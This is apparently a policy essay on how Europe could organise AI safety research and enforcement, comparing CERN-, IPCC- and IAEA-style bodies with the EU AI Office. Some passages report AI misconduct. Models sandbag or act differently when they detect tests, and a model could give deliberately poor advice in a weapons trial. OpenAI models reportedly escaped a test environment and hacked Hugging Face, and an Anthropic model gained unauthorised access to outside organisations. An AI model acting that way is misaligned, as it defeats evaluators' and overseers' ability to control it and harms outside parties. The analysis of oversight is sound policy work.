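- Scaling programmes would use these methods to train large models, both general-purpose ones and specialised ones for fields such as materials science.
- Applied programmes would develop products for purposes such as cybersecurity and running power grids.
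- Hardware programmes would work on efficient chips and on tamper-resistant features that help to verify how people use them.

Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least a quarter of the spending on computing and staff for foundational research, because they fear that the money would otherwise go to work with quick results. Even if all of this research were about safety, up to three quarters of the laboratory's resources could go to building things.

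The laboratory would fund many risky programmes and expect most to fail. The blueprint suggests that success in about 10% of them would be enough if those successes were large. This approach comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet, and from newer agencies in Britain and Germany modelled on it. A programme director would spend three months refining an idea and defending it before experts. If the idea survived, the director would have five to seven years and wide freedom to hire and award grants.

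Some programmes would run through universities and companies across Europe. Others would need full-time teams at a central site, either because the work depends on long collaboration or because it is sensitive. The laboratory would put each programme in a lower or an upper security tier. For example, research on AI for cybersecurity might go in the upper tier, because criminals could use the same methods for attacks. Upper-tier work would almost always stay in-house.

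The laboratory would share its models according to how dangerous they were. It would start by releasing them openly so that small companies could build on them. If models became too risky to release openly, it would license the weights to approved firms for a fee. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and sell access through its own product team.

A board of political representatives would control the body, with one from each member country and perhaps one from the Commission to break ties. Countries that invested more could have more votes. The board would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions about training larger models or releasing them, but it would not handle daily management.

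Two groups of independent experts would advise the laboratory. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose, and would publish parts of those audits without interference from management. It would also draft a plan for tightening the laboratory's governance as AI becomes more capable. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on whether to scale up or release a model. It would also help write the laboratory's safety rules and audit whether staff followed them. Its members would not answer to the executive director.

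The founding members would be countries from the EU and the wider European Economic Area, together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the more sensitive research. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. The other members could suspend or expel a country that passed secret technology to outsiders.

The CFG laboratory would differ greatly from CERN. CAIRNE attributes CERN's success partly to purely public funding and a governing body on which every country has both a scientific and a political delegate. The CFG laboratory would take private money, sell licences and put only political representatives on its main board. It would also keep secrets and might weight votes by investment. Some of these changes are sensible because AI differs from physics, but the commercial ones are there because the laboratory is also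 meant to help European industry.

### Building models and judging them

Suppose the laboratory has spent two years training a large model. Several member countries have told voters about the jobs it will bring, and European firms are waiting to license it. The scientists then run the trial of whether it helps novices make weapons, and the result is inconclusive. They could delay the release to run a larger trial, or release the model on the grounds that nobody has shown it to be dangerous. They would face much the same pressure that critics fear inside the AI Office, except that it would push only towards release.

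The blueprint's expert boards are meant to counter this. Their members wouldn't report to management, and some of their audits would be public. But they could only advise on whether to release a model. The decision would rest with representatives of the governments that paid for it and hoped to benefit from it. Petropoulos and colleagues also suggest that income from selling access to the most dangerous models could exceed what the research programmes need, which would give the laboratory a financial reason to release the models that most needed caution.

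The best argument for letting a safety laboratory build models is that it can't do some of the research otherwise. If a safety method requires a different kind of model from the start, nobody can test it on a finished commercial one. A laboratory that trained its own models also wouldn't have to ask companies for permission. And a public laboratory has no shareholders, so its scientists might well face less commercial pressure than safety teams inside companies.

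These are good reasons to train models, but not to sell or license them. A laboratory could train a model for an experiment, publish what it learned and never offer the model to anyone. This would avoid most of the conflict, since no customer would be waiting for a favourable result. But governments may be much keener to pay for a laboratory that promises economic growth than for one that only finds problems, and CFG's estimated cost of €30–35 billion over three years would be hard to justify on safety grounds alone.

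A laboratory with products would also make a poor judge of other companies' models. OpenAI could reasonably object if a competitor's scientists tested its model and sent the results to the Commission. The laboratory might itself fall under the AI Act, which exempts models built solely for research but not those that a developer puts on the market. Petropoulos and colleagues partly accept this, since they want the laboratory to have the kind of safety framework that the Act's code of practice prescribes. The AI Office would then have to supervise a developer backed by European governments, and would need its own scientists to do so. The blueprint would therefore support a good deal of safety research without moving safety evaluation out of the regulator.

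### RAISE, the network the EU has built

The European Commission's own initiative, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), is intended to help scientists use AI. Chiang Jurado (2026), in *Cross-disciplinary reuse of BioImage.IO AI models in Galaxy*, describes it as connecting computing, data, expertise, funding, training and communities across Europe. For now, it concentrates on finding out what researchers need. Its registry of good practice includes a project that lets researchers in any field analyse images with AI models without powerful computers of their own.

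RAISE has no central laboratory. Its website, the RAISE Hub, opened on 15 October 2026 as a single place to find people, data and computing power, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). The Commission also started a scheme for companies and foundations to pledge resources to scientists. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia among the first to pledge. CERN itself takes part, working with Mistral on what they call the largest foundation model in physics.

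Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports initial funding of €107 million for RAISE, rising to more than €3 billion a year by 2028. The larger figure probably covers all AI spending in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, rather than RAISE alone, since it matches the Commission's target for that spending.

RAISE has a working group on "trustworthy AI". Its *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* uses the term to cover transparency, reproducibility, data protection and ethics in research that uses AI. A scientist might learn from it how to report the use of a language model in a paper. Testing whether that model could help someone make a weapon is a different job, and RAISE would be badly placed to do it while relying on gifts from the companies that make such models.

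In its advice on designing RAISE, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) recommended a central hub with concentrated computing power, in-house teams and restricted access to sensitive work, plus a network of researchers elsewhere. So far, the Commission has created something like the network but not the hub.

Hoos and Irgens of CAIRNE complain more sharply, accusing Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the Commission of "playing with words". In February 2025 von der Leyen said she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI, and the Commission later described two programmes as akin to one. These are the AI Gigafactories, a series of supercomputers across Europe, and AI for Science, which is largely a bundle of research grants. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, said in Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) that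 countries founded CERN to advance fundamental science together, and that building ever bigger facilities was not the aim in itself.

Hoos and Irgens criticise the Gigafactories and the grants, but RAISE does no better by their standards. They credit CERN's success to its treaty, its independence from industry and from any single organisation, its mixed council, its stable long-term funding, its single site, and the visiting scientists who take knowledge home. RAISE belongs to the Commission, accepts help from industry and consists largely of websites. The Commission will review the companies' pledges every year, whereas CERN's members are obliged by treaty to pay. RAISE may still spread knowledge well among scientists.

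CAIRNE is right that RAISE isn't a CERN for AI, but that doesn't make RAISE a failure. It resembles what the Commission's scientific advisers meant by the phrase in 2024, help for scientists who want to use AI. The danger is that governments will think they have already built a CERN-like laboratory. If Europe wants a public body for AI safety research, it will have to create one separately or add that research to RAISE's remit.

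### A panel like the IPCC

Frazier thinks a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would be easier to build than one modelled on CERN. The IPCC brings experts together to review published research and agree on what the evidence shows, but does no experiments itself. An AI version would do the same for AI risks at fixed intervals, much more often than the IPCC, which takes six or seven years over each assessment.

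His case is mostly practical. A panel needs no data centre, and governments could keep their own computers and experts. AI research already goes on in many places, so reviewing it where it is may be easier than moving it to one site. A panel also involves governments in the process, which could make them more likely to act on the result. The IPCC's 195 member governments decide on its work by consensus, and they and outside experts comment on its drafts. For one part of its fifth assessment, 800 experts and 26 governments commented on the second draft alone. Frazier argues that this scrutiny gives the reports much of their authority. The first report, in 1990, helped bring about the United Nations climate convention.

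He acknowledges the weaknesses. IPCC authors are volunteers, and some find the work unsustainable even on the present timetable. AI experts could earn more doing other work, and they would have to report far more often. About 25 countries fund the IPCC, all voluntarily. When the United States stopped paying in 2017, the IPCC lost nearly half of its annual operating budget.

The best reply is that a panel can only review existing research. The IPCC draws on decades of measurements from publicly funded satellites, ships and laboratories. Research on frontier AI has no comparable base, partly because companies control access to the models. If nobody outside a company has tested whether its model behaves differently when it detects a test, a panel won't find out by reading published papers. The panel could usefully report that the evidence is missing, but someone would still have to run the experiment.

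There are also more expert panels now than when Frazier wrote in September 2024. The first *International AI Safety Report*, produced by about 100 experts and backed by some 30 countries, appeared in January 2025. The AI Act's scientific panel now advises the AI Office. Europe has more people to summarise the evidence than it had two years ago, so the case for spending additional money on producing evidence is stronger.

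Frazier's doubts about feasibility also apply mainly to a worldwide laboratory. He wants a body that includes many countries and probably AI companies, and he thinks a group the size of CERN's founding membership would be too small to pay for it. But he also says CERN got going quickly because its founders were neighbours with similar aims and values. A European safety laboratory could begin similarly, among countries that already share a budget and a court. It would be easier to start than his worldwide body, and cheaper if it studied models without trying to build the best ones. It would still have to persuade AI companies, most of them based in the United States, to let it examine their models.

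## The case for keeping scientists inside the regulator

A laboratory modelled on CERN would have to ask AI companies for access to their models, whereas the AI Office can order them to provide it. One argument for keeping scientists in the Office is that such orders are of little use unless somebody there knows what to demand and can recognise an evasive answer. Scientists who work on real cases also learn which questions affect the regulator's decisions. In an emergency, one organisation can probably act sooner than two, and will find it harder to shift the blame.

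### Reading a company's safety report

Suppose a company sends the Commission a report on its own trial of whether a model helps novices make weapons. Of the 30 volunteers who used the model, 12 finished the laboratory tasks, compared with 9 of the 30 who used only web search. The company concludes, correctly, that there was no statistically significant effect. A lawyer checking the figures would find nothing wrong, but a statistician would notice that the 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to 34 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50%, the company would have needed about 90 volunteers in each group.

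A regulator without scientists would have to trust the company's conclusion or pay somebody else to check it. Many of the people best able to check it work for AI companies or rely on them for access and computing power. Uuk (2026) warns that oversight loses independence when regulators and safety researchers depend on the same few firms for data, computing power and expertise. The warning appears in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk's comments for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Employing scientists is one way for a regulator to reduce that dependence, and the American nuclear regulator has its own research office partly for this reason.

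This argument justifies keeping some of the Office's scientists, but not necessarily all of them. Reading reports critically takes fewer people than running trials. But someone who has never run a trial will probably be worse at spotting flaws in one, and good scientists may not stay in a job that consists only of reviewing other people's work. The Office therefore probably needs to do at least some testing and research of its own.

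### What legal powers can open

In March 2026 the Commission drafted more detailed rules on its access to models under Article 92. Under the draft, it could demand a model's weights, inspect the systems that run the model, and have every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It could also require the company to switch off any logging that would let the company follow the tests.

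Uuk supports these provisions, citing a 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR acknowledged that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately done badly without METR noticing. In the weapon trial, a model that recognised the tasks as a test might give the volunteers poor advice, and testers who saw only its answers could mistake this for ignorance. With the weights, they could also look inside the model for signs of knowledge missing from its answers, although such methods are far from perfect. The rule on logging matters because a company that could watch the tests might adjust the model during them.

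Uuk would go further than the draft by letting the Commission test a model both with and without its safeguards, because a filter can hide a dangerous ability that somebody may later unlock. Uuk would also have evaluations last longer for riskier and more complex models, whereas the draft left their length to the Commission.

Companies rarely have to give comparable access to testers who have no power to require it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups, including the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the US Senate that September that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for mandatory audits by independent evaluators.

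However, scientists don't have to work in the AI Office to use its powers. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint outside experts, so it could use its own authority to send scientists from a separate laboratory into a company. They would have this access only for that evaluation, and would have to ask companies for access again once it ended. The Office's own scientists could build up experience from one case to the next, as far as confidentiality rules allowed.

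### Who should do the testing

Since the Commission can appoint outsiders, their independence matters too. The draft required the Commission to consider whether an expert had shared owners, managers, staff, resources or contracts with a model's maker over the previous 12 months. Uuk compares this with the longer periods used by two EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare relevant interests from the past five. The draft also left out research grants, access to computing power and seats on advisory boards, and did not require experts to declare conflicts of interest.

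Strict rules could leave the Commission with hardly anyone to appoint, so Uuk proposes phasing them in:

- No evaluator could have current ties to any maker of general-purpose models.
- Past ties would not count until 2 August 2028, so that people could move straight from AI companies into evaluation.
- After that date, a conflict of interest with any maker in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert. For the two years before that, the Commission would consider only ties to the company under evaluation.
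- All experts would publish their interests from the past three years, and would have to wait 12 months after an appointment before joining a model's maker.

This is a sensible compromise for a small field, although the first evaluators may be judging their former colleagues' work. The rules would protect evaluators from companies but not from the Commission. Uuk would require the Commission to dismiss an expert whose independence people could reasonably doubt. That is clearly right for somebody with a hidden consultancy, but the Commission would also be judging the independence of experts whose findings might damage its own case.

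### The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument

A tester with perfect access could find that a model is dangerous and still be unable to do anything about it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) complained that Britain's AI safety institute, then about six months old, could not block a release or insist on better safeguards. The paper compared this to testing a drug against its manufacturer's own standards, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It concluded that testing is "only meaningful" if the law lets somebody keep an unsafe product off the market.

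The argument is partly about the quality of the science. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current tests suited companies better than regulators or the public. Commercial pressure inside the large technology companies favoured tests of performance and of embarrassing failures, even when other failures might do society more harm. Drug companies also help to design the trials of their own products, but they have to convince a regulator that can refuse approval. That power gives companies a reason to develop tests that give the regulator the information it needs.

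Small changes to a model can undo its safety features, so testers may approve one version while the public uses another. The Ada Lovelace Institute called this "bait-and-switch". A regulator with legal powers could also demand the new version and test it again.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Britain to make its testers part of a wider regulatory structure, working with sector regulators. New laws would let them demand models, training data and documents, and both the testers and the regulators could block unsafe models or products. The institute noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested that industry fees might be necessary.

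The Ada Lovelace Institute was more cautious in a fuller report that July. UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* reports that the recommendations included giving regulators powers to scrutinise models and possibly block their release. More recently, the institute has warned that the British government still lacks ways to measure whether its oversight mechanisms work (Horton 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). The same could become true of the AI Office, whose formal powers don't show that it uses them well.

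"Only meaningful" seems too strong. Testers without enforcement powers can tell a company about a weakness, and the company may fix it to avoid a scandal. The argument also shows that somebody must be able to act on the tests, but not that testers and enforcers should work for the same organisation. A separate laboratory might satisfy most of the argument if the Commission had to respond to the laboratory's findings by a deadline.

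The EU already has some of the powers the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted for Britain. Companies don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, but the March draft would let the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure.

### Real cases and emergencies

A researcher free to choose a topic might study how models learn to recognise tests, while a scientist on a case may have to work out whether a trial of the March version of a model is still a good guide to the version on sale in June. Few journals would be interested in the answer, but an order to withdraw the model could fail in court without it. The AI Office's scientists can also read companies' confidential replies about safety incidents, so they may learn of a new kind of failure before anyone publishes a paper on it. The *Science* paper on proportionate testing, written by AI Office staff and others,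 suggests that casework can also lead to publishable science.

The drawback is that most cases concern known dangers. If the Office's scientists studied only those, they would be badly prepared for new ones.

Having scientists close to its cases helps a regulator most in an emergency. Suppose the scientific panel warns the Office on a Friday that a newly released model is helping criminals attack hospital computers. Scientists in the Office who already know the model could tell the lawyers over the weekend how solid the evidence is and which safeguards might help. Scientists at a separate laboratory might first need clearance to see the company's confidential files, and might have other commitments.

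The March draft would let the Commission order interim measures against a serious risk. Uuk wants the final rules to state explicitly that these measures can cover models already on the market, and to let the Commission impose them both before and after it opens formal proceedings. A full evaluation would be much slower, because the Commission must first consult the AI Board and a trial with 200 volunteers would take more than a couple of days. In-house scientists can therefore save time mainly by judging whether the existing evidence justifies a temporary order, which the Commission would need to know first.

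A large institution has its own delays. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* calls the AI Office a prime example of a safety body that grew out of existing institutions. It describes this approach as potentially more comprehensive, but also more bureaucratic, than starting afresh, as Britain did. A single organisation that needs six signatures to send an urgent order may be slower than two organisations that have rehearsed what to do.

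If the hospital attacks continued, the European Parliament could ask one commissioner why the Office had not acted. With research and regulation in separate institutions, the laboratory's director could point to a warning sent weeks earlier, and the Commission's lawyers could reply that it was too hedged to justify an order.

But a single body in charge is accountable only if outsiders can see what it did. In August 2026 five Democratic senators pressed the Trump administration over its unpredictable oversight of frontier models and its opaque standards for judging their risks to national security, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Putting scientists and enforcers together could make such secrecy worse, because no second institution would have its own record of the findings.

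### The Schatz–Warner bill

In September 2026 Warner and another Democratic senator, Brian Schatz, introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the US Department of Commerce. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the board would evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, and that companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Developers would also have to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

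The bill would therefore join assessment and rule-making in one body. It is less clear whether that body would also punish violations, because neither Mills nor Roll Call specifies whether the board would impose the penalties itself.

When Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 29 September, the Republican senator Ted Cruz objected, arguing that the bill would give the board and the department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges". In Europe the Court of Justice can already cancel or change the Commission's fines, which partly answers this objection. But the Court steps in only after the Commission has gathered the evidence and made its decision.

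American lawmakers have also proposed separating assessment from enforcement. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) summarises a bill under which outside auditors would check developers, and the Attorney General or participating states could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Congress's own auditors would report every year on whether the outside auditors were still independent of the AI industry, which suggests that this separation wouldn't remove the danger of regulatory capture.

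### Protecting the scientists who stay

The main objection is that the scientists may bend their findings to suit the case team, or never get round to research. This can happen without anyone putting pressure on them, because the lawyers' requests can each be reasonable and still take up the whole year.

Supporters of one body can reply with functional separation. Three safeguards would do most of the work:

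- **A protected budget** would reserve staff and computing power for long-term research. If the Office had 30 safety scientists, to invent a number, it might keep 10 of them on projects lasting several years. The head of enforcement could borrow them only in an emergency, for a limited time and with a public explanation.
- **Published assessments** would make it harder to bury an awkward result. The Office would have to fix its methods before each trial and publish the results whichever side they helped, apart from trade secrets and dangerous details.
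- **A right to dissent** would let a scientist attach a signed disagreement to the official assessment. Managers could not remove it or punish its author, and whoever decided the case would have to read it.

The March draft did not require the Commission to publish its findings. Uuk's comments recommend that it release a summary after every evaluation and let independent researchers and civil society groups submit evidence during a case. The comments don't propose a protected budget or a right to dissent for the Commission's own scientists.

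Together, the safeguards would give the scientists roughly the autonomy that the American forensic science committee was willing to accept inside a police department. But the safeguards would still depend on the Commission, which could remove them by internal decision if it had created them that way, perhaps in the middle of an awkward case. Writing them into the AI Act would make them harder to remove, but the Parliament and the member states would have to agree. Even then, a law could not easily stop managers from promoting the scientists who caused them the least trouble.

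The right to dissent might also go largely unused. The company's lawyers would want to see any dissent, and it would be unfair to hide evidence that helped the company's defence. A scientist would know that three critical pages could defeat a case colleagues had spent a year on. Some would write them anyway, but others would decide that their doubts were not quite serious enough to put in writing.

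The safeguards also conflict with the reasons for keeping the scientists in the Office. If the lawyers can't call on the research team, the Office loses some of its speed. And if companies confide in the protected researchers, the researchers will have to decide whether to tell the enforcers, who are their own colleagues. Researchers in a separate laboratory would face the same dilemma, but with enforcers from another organisation.

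## The case for enforcement before any new research body

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie dismisses a CERN for AI as a distraction. He thinks that enforcement and political will are much scarcer than research, and he disputes that Europe needs more safety science, which people debating where to put its safety scientists take for granted. Segerie helped to draft the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and two partners launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. A red line here is a limit that no developer may cross, whatever the benefits.

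### Three versions of a CERN for AI

Segerie distinguishes three institutions that people might have in mind. In the most ambitious version, the leading companies would pause and then build advanced AI in a single joint project. He thinks this could make AI safer and would support it if governments made a credible offer, but he expects the companies' heads to refuse. Even Mistral, which is well behind the leaders, would probably resist joining.

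Governments are more likely to fund a European laboratory that builds its own models. One critic expects those models to be two or three generations behind unless everyone else paused, and a weaker European model would give American and Chinese companies no reason to be more careful. This objection applies to the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint.

The third version is a research centre with no power over companies. He objects that it wouldn't change their incentives, since a company could ignore its findings without consequence. This seems too quick, because a research centre can matter a good deal if somebody else can act on its findings, as the Commission now can. The American insurers' institute that crash-tests cars has no power over carmakers either, yet regulators have tightened their rules in response to its tests.

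### Red lines first, inspectors second

Segerie wants governments to agree on red lines now and then create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He argues that there is already political support for this. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency is to set a classified threshold for models' hacking abilities. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have called for a body like the IAEA, and the head of Anthropic has called for red lines with enforcement.

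He also claims that international governance usually works in this order, citing the AI Act, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, but in each case an institution or a research agreement came before the binding rules. The Commission created the AI Office before the AI Act became law. The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ozone convention of 1985 mainly committed states to cooperate on research and monitoring, and binding cuts followed in 1987. The cases do support the weaker claim that governments can make commitments before experts have settled every technical detail, and tighten them later.

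One of the argument's two premises is that AI could cause a catastrophe within months or a few years. If it couldn't do so that soon, Europe would have time to build a laboratory and use its research to write better rules, so there would be less reason to put enforcement first. The short timeline also weakens the case for part of Segerie's own plan, because a treaty and an international inspectorate would take years too, but the AI Office already has its powers and could make a difference sooner.

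The other premise is that enforcement and political will are the main bottleneck. But regulators can't apply a ban on dangerous models if nobody can yet tell which models are dangerous. In that case, research has to come first or at least proceed alongside the rules.

Even if both premises are true, a laboratory distracts from enforcement only if it takes something enforcement needs, such as money, specialists or ministers' attention. A small research centre would take much less of these than a laboratory costing tens of billions of euros.

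### How the IAEA differs from CERN

CERN's members jointly fund research, whereas most members of the IAEA agree to let outsiders inspect them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member state without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. The state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, take samples, and leave cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved material between visits. If there are discrepancies, the agency's director general reports to a board of 35 member states, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

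The International Atomic Energy Agency can't punish countries itself. In 2006 its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of 2002, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency modelled on it would have less power over companies than the European Commission has in Europe, and would depend on governments to act on its reports. Unlike a CERN-style body, it would have a right to inspect.

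The IAEA is also a poor example of separating the promotion of a technology from its regulation. It has a statutory duty to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", so as well as inspecting reactors, it helps countries use nuclear technology, for example to treat cancer. It also has its own laboratories, some of which analyse the samples that inspectors bring back.

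*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency with the same dual role. It would promote research and share the benefits of AI, and it would also check that countries follow the rules. This would give states something in return for accepting inspections, which might be necessary to persuade them to join. But the agency would then face the same conflict of aims as the AI Office.

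### The AI Office's first cases

The AI Act's first months of enforcement provide some evidence about whether Europe mainly lacks laws, the will to enforce them, or knowledge. Enforcement began just after two serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. That summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

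In July the companies already had duties under the Act, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had pointed out that requests for information and access to models would become mandatory only in August. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on reporting by Euronews.

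The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It mainly asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine.

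The Commission had enough legal power to make these requests and, at least at first, enough will. Detailed rules on how it evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine had entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Commission also has to know whether the companies' answers are true. CeSIA and other groups urged the EU in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, to enforce the Act fully, including through fines and removal from the market. They also asked it to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results. CeSIA, one of the main organisations behind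 the call for red lines, therefore accepts that enforcement needs technical expertise.

In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, some of them from the Act's scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. The companies presumably already knew most of the answers, so a legal demand was the right way to get them.

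The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company may not know how much its own monitoring misses, and the threat of a fine won't give it that knowledge. Europe lacked that knowledge, and in late November the scientific panel was still working out the scope of its first projects on evaluations and loss of control.

It's harder to tell from outside how much political will the Commission has. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, as saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. It also summarises a late-September *New York Times* article, which reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation. They feared the economic and geopolitical consequences if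 other countries didn't follow. The article also blamed tight budgets and a safety unit of only about 40 people.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was still "currently assessing" OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies and could open formal investigations that month. Four months is a short time for a case that may end up in court, so the absence of a fine doesn't show much yet. There would be more reason to suspect the Commission of weak will if the replies confirmed serious failures and it had still opened no investigation by the summer of 2027.

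### Tests before release

The AI Act may still have a large gap, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The OpenAI models escaped during a test, and Constantin reports that lawyers say the exclusion means the Act doesn't cover such testing. If they are right, a company could be liable under the Act if its model hacks someone after release, but not if the model does so before release.

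Virkkunen disagrees, and said in October that the Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models", according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Act's text partly supports her. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, a duty that would mean little if the Act did not apply before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

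The exclusion in Article 2, which concerns models not yet on the market, has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is operating in the real world, but a court might not apply the exception because its developer never meant to test it there. A company would also find it harder to rely on the exclusion if it was already selling the escaped model in Europe.

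More safety research wouldn't settle any of this. Even if scientists established exactly how the models escaped, the Commission might still be unable to fine OpenAI for it. Either a court will have to interpret the exclusion, or the Parliament and member states will have to rewrite it. Of the problems in the Act's first months, this one fits Segerie's argument best.

### The Finnish–Norwegian call

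Norway and Finland have led the most prominent recent attempt to build political will for international limits. On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by von der Leyen and leaders or ministers from 20 countries. Four days later 26 countries had signed, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), but the United States and China had not. Britain, Japan and India had not signed at the launch either, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

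The signatories want mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also call on UN members to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when a model crosses a capability threshold.

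This institution would resemble the IAEA much more than CERN. The call includes no research role for it, although governments would have to share scientific expertise in some other way. It might not be a full inspectorate either, because to "enable verification" could mean sending international inspectors into data centres or only agreeing on methods for national bodies to use. The signatories ask states only to explore the idea, and they don't specify who could demand access to a model or what would happen to a company that refused.

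Some governments have continued the discussion. Britain and Norway agreed in November to cooperate more closely on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, which CeSIA and the other groups behind the open letter want the EU to support. The Commission is still seeking a global agreement despite American opposition.

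### Limits that nobody can measure

A body that convenes states when a model crosses a capability threshold must be able to tell when one has. The main objection to putting enforcement first is that inspectors can't verify compliance with a limit that nobody knows how to measure.

Nuclear inspectors know what to look for. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as roughly the amount of plutonium that might be enough to make a bomb. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and inspection doesn't change how it behaves.

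A red line for AI might prohibit any model that raises novices' success in the stand-in weapon tasks by more than 15 percentage points. In the first invented trial, the estimated increase was 20 points, but the true increase could plausibly have been as low as 9, so an inspector couldn't be confident that the model had crossed the line. Reducing the margin of error from about 11 points to 5 would take around 460 volunteers in each group instead of 100. Even then, the doubts about stand-in tasks and about models that deliberately do badly would remain.

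Segerie has partly conceded the point. When a critic insisted that the central question was what the red lines should be, he agreed that some are useless. He said he had not been advocating the red line proposed by a speaker at the UN Security Council, that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. He referred the critic to more concrete examples in the material accompanying the Global Call.

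Governments could instead limit computing power, which is easier to measure. Belfield explains that they already use it as a rough proxy for danger, because people often learn what a model can do only after training it. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Inspectors could compare a data centre's chips with its owner's declarations. They could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

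Computing power is an imperfect proxy, however. If developers find training methods that need less of it, a model below the limit could be as dangerous as one above it a year earlier. Belfield accepts that large efficiency gains would greatly weaken the case for such an agency.

Rules about how companies behave don't require a measure of danger. Nobody needed a new scientific method to see that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. A government could require companies to keep untested agents off the internet and to report every escape within a few days, and inspectors could check both today. Europe could make and enforce such rules before it has a laboratory. But limits on what a model can do require research, and the Finnish–Norwegian call relies on such limits.

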